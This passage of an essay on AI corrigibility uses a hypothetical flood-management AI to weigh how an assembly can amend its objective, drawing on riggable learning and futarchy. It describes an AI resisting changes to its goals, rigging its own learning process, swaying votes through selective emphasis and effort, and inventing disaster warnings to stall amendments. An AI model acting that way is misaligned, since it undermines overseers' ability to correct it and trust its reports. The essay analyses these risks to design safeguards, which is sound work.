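*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a related condition to reach a more hopeful result. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to benefit from refining its values before acting, provided it doesn't expect the refinement to push its preferences in a particular direction. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Members of the assembly might similarly discover that most families mainly dread leaving their neighbours, and that the AI could move whole streets to higher ground together.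 But the theorem is about people who work out more precisely what they already value, so it gives the AI no reason to welcome an amendment that simply replaces its values.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push it towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. They imagine a child choosing between banking, which earns 10 points, and medicine, which earns 1. The child knows that its mother will recommend banking and its father medicine, so it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. In their simulation, an agent that knew both parents would recommend medicine avoided asking either and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct objective.

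As a remedy, they suggest tying the objective to something the agent can't influence, such as what somebody *would have* written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. For the flood AI, this might be the weight that members would have put on a forced move if the AI had never advised them, though somebody would still have to estimate that weight. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, and a power to amend the AI's objective lets people do this.

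### Accepting a vote without learning from it

Some researchers try to make AI accept correction without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes compensating an agent for a change of objective. The flood AI expects 491 points if it keeps the old objective and 487.6 if it adopts the new one, so its designers would add 3.4 points to its score when the amendment took effect. The AI would then gain nothing by blocking the vote or encouraging it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making an AI with any goal accept updates, even if it isn't trying to satisfy human preferences.

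Others give obedience strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of situations, no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It therefore gives the agent several reward functions, and the agent consults the ones for safety before the one for its task. Benavoli and colleagues rank an instruction to shut down above any amount of success at the task.

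These designs may be better than uncertainty at making the AI accept an amendment, but they don't make its warning more informative. Armstrong's compensated agent pursues its old objective until the change, and a warning based on that objective would be as circular as one from an AI that intended to resist.

### What members need to know to use the warning

A warning from an uncertain AI gives a member evidence if it reflects something about people's values that she didn't already know. Suppose the AI began with a probability of 0.5 that the new objective was right. It then interviewed residents, and their answers were four times as likely if the old objective was right as if the new one was. Those answers lowered its probability to 0.2.

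A supporter of the amendment who was 90 percent sure of the new objective shouldn't adopt the AI's figure of 0.2, because it includes a starting point that she doesn't share. But if she trusts the interviews, she should divide her odds of 9 to 1 by four. That lowers her confidence to about 69 percent and changes her expected result from a gain of 0.24 billion to a loss of 0.51 billion. The warning therefore gives her a reason to vote no that doesn't assume the old objective is right. If the 0.2 had been the designers' guess, she would have learned only what they thought.

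To make this calculation, she needs the AI to report the strength of its evidence separately from its starting probabilities. It should identify the people it interviewed and who chose them, since a hundred interviews in the downstream city might deserve little weight. It should also list the objectives it considered and the unit it used to compare them, so members can see whether it allowed for the possibility that forced moves matter.

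If the AI also treats the vote as evidence, it should disclose the error rate it assumes for the assembly and where that figure came from. Members can then ask it to redo the calculation with a different rate. With the AI's starting probability of 0.2, the verdict changes from harmful to beneficial when the assumed chance of wrongly passing the amendment falls below 4.5 percent. Members may disagree about whether their assembly is that reliable, but they can look for past errors in votes whose results both sides now regret.

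## Keeping forecasts from deciding what the goals should be

A government can keep its forecasts apart from its goals by making different people responsible for each. Robin Hanson proposes a system of government based on this division, which he calls *futarchy* and sums up as voting on values but betting on beliefs. In *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Betting markets would choose the policies, and any proposal would become law once market prices clearly implied that it would raise the measure.

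No country has tried this. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson says that a crypto organisation called MetaDAO operates this way and that a health agency based in India has been running experiments.

### How a conditional bet works

To judge a proposal, traders have to estimate what would happen with it and without it, although only one of these will happen. Hanson's solution is a bet that is cancelled if a stated condition isn't met. Suppose a country uses the flood AI's old objective, divided by 1,000, as its welfare measure, and somebody proposes a storm barrier. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays the final measure in dollars, so a score of 493 would pay 49.3 cents. They get their money back if the country doesn't build the barrier, so they need to think only about futures with one. A separate market covers the futures without one. If the prices settle at 49.3 cents with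 the barrier and 49.1 cents without it, traders expect the barrier to add 2 points, and the proposal becomes law.

A trader who expects the barrier to bring the score to 496 can buy assets at 49.3 cents and expect to make 0.3 cents on each if the country builds the barrier. Her purchases push the price up, which adds her knowledge to the estimate.

In the 2007 version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson reports that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, and major opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, objects that a poll is a snapshot, not a forecast. In each case, people could agree afterwards on what had happened. Hanson similarly suggests interest rates as an early use for these markets, because most people accept growth, unemployment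 and inflation as signs of whether monetary policy has worked.

### Why markets may not choose the measure

Hanson makes an exception to his basic rule by barring markets from approving proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. He is also wary of letting markets change the political process that defines welfare. He reasons that traders would back a policy that raised the measured figure even if it did nothing for real welfare.

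The flood amendment shows why he needs the exception. If the assembly let a market decide whether to start counting forced moves, somebody would have to specify which measure determines the bets' payouts.

| Bets pay out according to | Price if the amendment fails | Price if it passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old measure | 49.1 cents | 48.8 cents | Rejected |
| The new measure | 48.7 cents | 48.76 cents | Approved |
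| Whichever measure is official at the time | 49.1 cents | 48.76 cents | Rejected, unless the drafters inflate the new measure |

If the bets pay out in the old measure, the market will reject any amendment whose only effect is to direct policy towards a different goal. Even if every trader were honest and well informed, the result would still be the flood AI's original warning, now backed by traders' money. If the bets pay out in the new measure, the market will never give a clear result against an amendment. If they pay out in whichever measure is official at the time, the market will approve an amendment that adds 10 points to every outcome, because the added points raise the price after passage to 49.76 cents.

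Hanson applies the exception to treaties in which each country agrees to give some weight to the other's welfare. He would split such a treaty so that voters decide whether to change the weights and the market decides the rest. For example, an upstream neighbour might offer to empty its reservoirs before each flood season if the assembly counts the neighbour's flood deaths at half weight. Traders can estimate how much the emptied reservoirs would lower the rivers, while the assembly decides how much foreign deaths matter.

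This split has a drawback. If the reservoirs added 2 billion and the new weight subtracted 0.5 billion, the treaty as a whole would be an improvement even by the old measure. A market's approval of the treaty would be informative, because the market could have predicted a net loss instead. Hanson's rule still doesn't let the market make the final decision on the weights, though the assembly could check the price before voting.

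### Arguing about a new measure

Hanson would have representatives start with something like GDP and improve it piece by piece. Supporters of a change would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new definition seems to get right and the old one wrong, and opponents would look for choices where the old one does better. Representatives would then decide which errors they could more easily tolerate.

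In the flood debate, supporters might describe a village of 500 people that the AI could clear to gain 10 million in output, with no effect on deaths. Under the old objective the AI would clear it, but under the new one it would count the forced moves as a loss of 50 million and leave the village alone. Opponents might reply with a village of the same size that the AI could clear to prevent three deaths. Under the old objective the AI would value those lives at 30 million and clear the village, but under the new one it would let the three people die. A member can judge both cases without first choosing an objective, so these arguments can persuade someone who is undecided.

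Hanson also mentions a suggestion by Peter McCluskey that gives markets a larger role. Representatives would assemble a pool of hypothetical choices, and a jury or the legislature would later decide a random sample of them. The official measure would be the one that speculators expected to agree with those decisions most often. This avoids the circularity because people's decisions settle the bets. However, whoever fills the pool has a good deal of power, because choices about clearing villages for small profits would favour the new objective, while choices about clearing them to save lives would favour the old one.

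Overcoming Bias' *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* lists a similar method of repeatedly asking random citizens to choose between two packages of outcomes and fitting a formula to their answers. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* describes a different scheme by Michael Abramowicz, in which markets predict whether people will later approve of a decision. We could use such a market to judge an amendment without using either objective. But people may come to approve of whatever they get, like the philosopher who would be glad of either career.

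### Where the rule can fail

Representatives could bypass the division by writing policies into the measure. In Hanson's example, they add a term that takes a large value if the government builds a particular road, so speculators would have to approve the road. He would let courts strike down such definitions, and he hopes the public would find them scandalous. At worst, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

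Leaks in the other direction are harder to spot. Suppose traders see a 40 percent chance that the assembly will adopt the flood amendment next year. The amendment would lower the old score by 3 billion, so the expected score is already 1.2 billion lower. Then someone proposes a 30-year contract to build the floodways that policy P needs, which would make the amendment so awkward that its chance would fall to 20 percent. That drop is worth 0.6 billion by the old measure, so the market would approve the contract even if it wasted 500 million. Hanson's rules forbid policies that substantially and systematically influence how welfare is defined, but a court might treat this one as an ordinary construction contract.

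Hanson does offer some protection to voters who are about to change their minds. A second market could veto a policy by estimating that it would lower welfare as the country will define it after a delay of perhaps a year. Traders would predict that definition, but the assembly would still choose it. Suppose a plan to force another 10,000 people to move gains 0.5 billion by the old measure. If traders are sure that the assembly will soon count each forced move as a loss of 100,000, they will expect the plan to lose 0.5 billion by next year's measure and will block it. If they think the change is only 40 percent likely, they will still expect a gain of 0.1 billion. Hanson intends the veto to catch oversights in the definition, and admits that it could give more power to representatives with private information about coming changes.

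A conditional price can also mislead because a decision is evidence about the world. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a project called the Bronze Bull, which traders know lowers welfare. It wins approval anyway because the bets on approval pay off in prosperous worlds.

The same could happen with the flood amendment. Suppose members have seen a confidential climate study and traders haven't. The study is equally likely to predict dry or wet decades. The assembly has an 80 percent chance of passing the amendment if the study predicts dry decades and a 20 percent chance if it predicts wet ones. Deaths would be 700 under P and 800 under Q in dry decades, and 1,100 and 1,200 in wet ones. The amendment causes 100 more deaths either way. But it is more likely to pass when the study predicts dry decades, so traders would expect 880 deaths if it passes and 1,020 if it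 fails, and the amendment would seem to save 140 lives.

Hanson proposes either having the insiders trade too or letting the market make the decision. Under his own rule, the market can't decide whether to change goals, so the assembly would need to publish the study or let its members bet.

Futarchy reminds Gelman of his own idea that formal decision rules are appropriate where people agree on goals and need to justify their choices carefully. Amendments usually come up because people disagree about goals, so a formal rule seems a poor way to decide on them. Gelman also points out, and Hanson concedes, that people might answer a happiness survey politically, with those who dislike the government saying they are unhappy. If the new objective relied on asking residents whether they felt forced to move, the amendment's supporters would have a reason to say yes.

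In his objection in Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen stresses democracy's ability to express people's views and maintain morale and cohesion more than its ability to calculate the best policy. A country that left policies to traders might lose some of those benefits, even if its voters kept control of the measure.

Hanson has since suggested using markets to help choose weights. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, proposes giving perhaps 30 percent of the measure to a "sacred" long-term goal, such as the date when a million people live in space, in the hope of preventing civilisation from collapsing. Early test markets could indicate which weight would work best. This is in tension with his rule, but it makes sense if voters have already agreed that preventing collapse is the aim and the weight is only a means. An assembly that had agreed to reduce forced moves below 5,000 could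 likewise ask the AI what weight would achieve that, but it couldn't ask whether 5,000 was the right target and treat the answer as a forecast.

### A form for the AI's report

Futarchy needs a single official number to settle its bets, and that number is hard to replace. Existing bets stay tied to the measure in force when traders made them. Overcoming Bias notes that frequent changes therefore leave many kinds of asset in circulation, which is a reason to change the measure less often. An assembly that only wants advice doesn't need a single number.

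Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, argues that a single measure is unfair to dissenters even if voters chose it, because only people who share the values behind it have official figures for what they care about. Her example is Britain's main index of consumer prices, which weights households by their spending. Campaigners who wanted to show how prices were rising for the poorest families had to rely on anecdotes. Similarly, if the AI published only scores under the old objective, the amendment's supporters would have to answer their opponents' statistics with stories about lost homes.

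Thoma recommends publishing several indicators without combining them, as New Zealand does for 12 aspects of well-being, or letting people set the weights themselves, as the OECD's Better Life Index does. The AI's report on an amendment could do both. The report below is for the flood amendment, after the assembly has closed the loophole about official removal orders. The ranges and the warning about wording are invented, like the rest of the example.

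| Part of the report | Entry for the flood amendment |
|---|---|
| Question | What would happen over 20 years if the assembly adopted this text, compared with keeping the present law? |
| Wording | The text doesn't say whether an evacuation lasting several years counts as a forced move. If it doesn't, the AI could use long evacuations to avoid the penalty. |
| Deaths | 1,000 instead of 900, or 100 more (range 50 to 150) |
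| Output | 498 billion instead of 500 billion, or 2 billion less (range 1.5 to 2.5) |
| People forced to move | 4,000 instead of 40,000, or 36,000 fewer (range 33,000 to 39,000) |
| Outcomes left out | Wildlife, historic buildings, and the effect on neighbours when part of a street leaves |
| Break-even weight on a forced move | 83,000 if a death counts as 10 million (range 63,000 to 104,000); 75,000 if a death counts as 7 million |
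| Score by the old objective | Falls from 491 to 488. This comparison could not have shown a gain. |
| Score by the new objective | Rises from 487 to 487.6. This comparison could not have shown a loss. |

The wording comes before the figures because the AI must know what the text allows before it can predict its own behaviour. If the assembly decides that long evacuations don't count, the AI must redo everything below that line. The question is about the effect of adopting the text, so the AI shouldn't lower its estimate of deaths just because a vote in favour would suggest members had seen good news about the weather.

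Each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. If the AI set all three figures to their worst values and then to their best, the break-even weight would run from about 51,000 to 121,000, but all three are unlikely to be that far off at once. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the range narrows to about 63,000 to 104,000. On the same assumptions, Q has about a 16 percent chance of turning out worse than P even for somebody who accepts the amendment's weight of 100,000. A supporter might want to know about that chance, which she can't learn from either score.

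There are reasons to keep the scores even though their direction was predictable. Some members hold one of these sets of weights, and a score saves them time. A gain by the old objective or a loss by the new one would also suggest that the amendment had some effect besides redirecting the AI. The AI should then replace the note beside the score with an explanation.

Members could also enter their own weights and see the result. Thoma says that the OECD's index gives its users little guidance on doing this, and a calculator for the flood amendment would at least need to show examples like the two villages. It should have no default weights, because if the weight on forced moves started at zero, members would first see the old objective's answer. Some members will have values that no weighted sum can express. Someone might think, for example, that scattering an entire town is worse than moving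 the same number of people from many towns. A map of the moves would help her more than the calculator.

The report should finish with the forecaster's past record and the results of any checks for bias. An AI that has gathered evidence about what residents want should report that evidence separately from its forecast.

### What the form can't prevent

An AI could fill in every line accurately and still sway the vote. Most people will hear only one sentence about the report, which could truthfully be "a hundred more people will die, though fewer will have to move" or "36,000 people will keep their homes, though some lives and output will be lost". The AI could also describe one drowned family in detail and give the removals only as a number, or publish the report the night before the vote.

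The AI could also be selective in its effort. If it spent a month looking for loopholes in amendments it disliked and an afternoon on the others, its warnings would all be genuine, but members would come to think that the amendments it disliked were badly drafted. The assembly can require the AI to search every amendment equally thoroughly and report in the same form, and let each side write its own summary. These rules help with the emphasis that people notice.

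Leaving out an alternative may do the most damage. Suppose that a policy T would spare 20,000 people a forced move but lead to 40 more deaths and 1.1 billion in lost output, a combined loss valued at 1.5 billion. Its break-even weight against P is 75,000. A member who values avoiding a forced move at 80,000 will conclude from the report that Q isn't worthwhile and vote to keep P. She would have preferred T, which the AI would have adopted if the bill had set the weight at 85,000. The report was accurate but compared only the two policies she was asked to vote on. Members could ask the AI what it would do at a series of different weights, and ask an outside team to look for policies it hadn't mentioned.

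Listing more outcomes helps only up to a point because, as Thoma acknowledges, people also have to be able to use the list. If the flood report covered 200 outcomes and didn't mention the removals until page 40, readers could miss them.

### Who decides

Even if the AI's warning is accurate, doesn't depend on disputed weights, and isn't slanted in its emphasis, the assembly may vote for the amendment. Whether anyone should be able to stop it is a separate question.

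Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued on 25 November 2026 that better or faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. His post, reproduced by NDTV Profit, followed an Axios report that people inside his company thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. He notes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but writes that his objection would hold even if it were true, and that the argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

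Amodei claims that even if an AI could forecast better than a parliament, this would not entitle it to rule. Someone who thinks governments are legitimate only because of their results could reject this premise, and the post offers little to persuade them. But there is another reason to withhold a veto from the flood AI. If it could block every amendment that it correctly predicted would lower the old score, no amendment that merely redirected its goals could take effect. If the veto covered only warnings that aren't circular, someone would have to decide which warnings those were, and if the AI decided, it would regain much of that power.

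Amodei distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and his views on automating such tasks are more mixed. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of Axios's report.

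Some decisions in flood protection are both tasks and government. Opening a sluice gate is a task, and deciding how much a home matters is government. Ordering a town to evacuate involves both, because acting quickly saves lives, but the order also depends on how much weight is given to people being forced out of their homes. On Amodei's distinction, the AI might reasonably give such orders using weights the assembly had set, but have no say over the weights.

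There is a good case for letting a forecast of catastrophe at least delay an amendment. Repealing a mistaken law doesn't revive the people it killed, and a large enough disaster might leave no assembly to repeal it. A delay also doesn't change who makes the final decision. Suppose the AI reports a 2 percent chance that following Q would cause a dam to fail and kill 200,000 people, a risk missing from its earlier forecast. The expected loss is 4,000 lives. If a six-month inspection had an even chance of finding and fixing the fault, it would save 2,000 lives on average, worth 20 billion by either objective. Under the new objective, waiting six months would give up only about 15 million of the amendment's expected benefit. Leaving aside the cost of the inspection, the delay would be worthwhile even if the AI had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold.

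Betting markets would be poor at giving this kind of warning because, as Hanson points out, nobody can collect on a bet if the world has ended, so prices reflect only futures in which the world survives. He suggests adding estimates of disasters narrowly avoided to the welfare measure. An assembly worried about the worst outcomes would therefore have to rely on forecasters more than on traders.

The same arithmetic makes the power to delay dangerous. If even a forecast exaggerated a thousandfold justifies waiting, an AI that wanted to keep its old objective would need only to predict a faintly plausible disaster. Ten such warnings, each causing a six-month delay, would hold up an amendment for five years. During each delay, about 900 people would have to leave homes that the amendment would have let them keep.

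The assembly could limit this by allowing only one delay for each amendment, which would end automatically unless members voted to extend it. It could also require a second forecaster to find the risk independently, and reserve the right to waive the delay. The rule would have to cover the existing policy as well. If the AI found a 2 percent chance that P's floodways would drown a city, the same caution would be a reason to suspend P. A rule that could delay only amendments would exempt the old objective from that scrutiny.

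Members would need to define a catastrophe before they knew which amendment would be proposed. If the threshold were 10,000 deaths, whether an amendment would reach it would at least be a factual question. But some supporters of the flood amendment would say that emptying a city of 200,000 people is also a catastrophe, even if everyone gets out alive, and the assembly would have to vote on whether to count that too.
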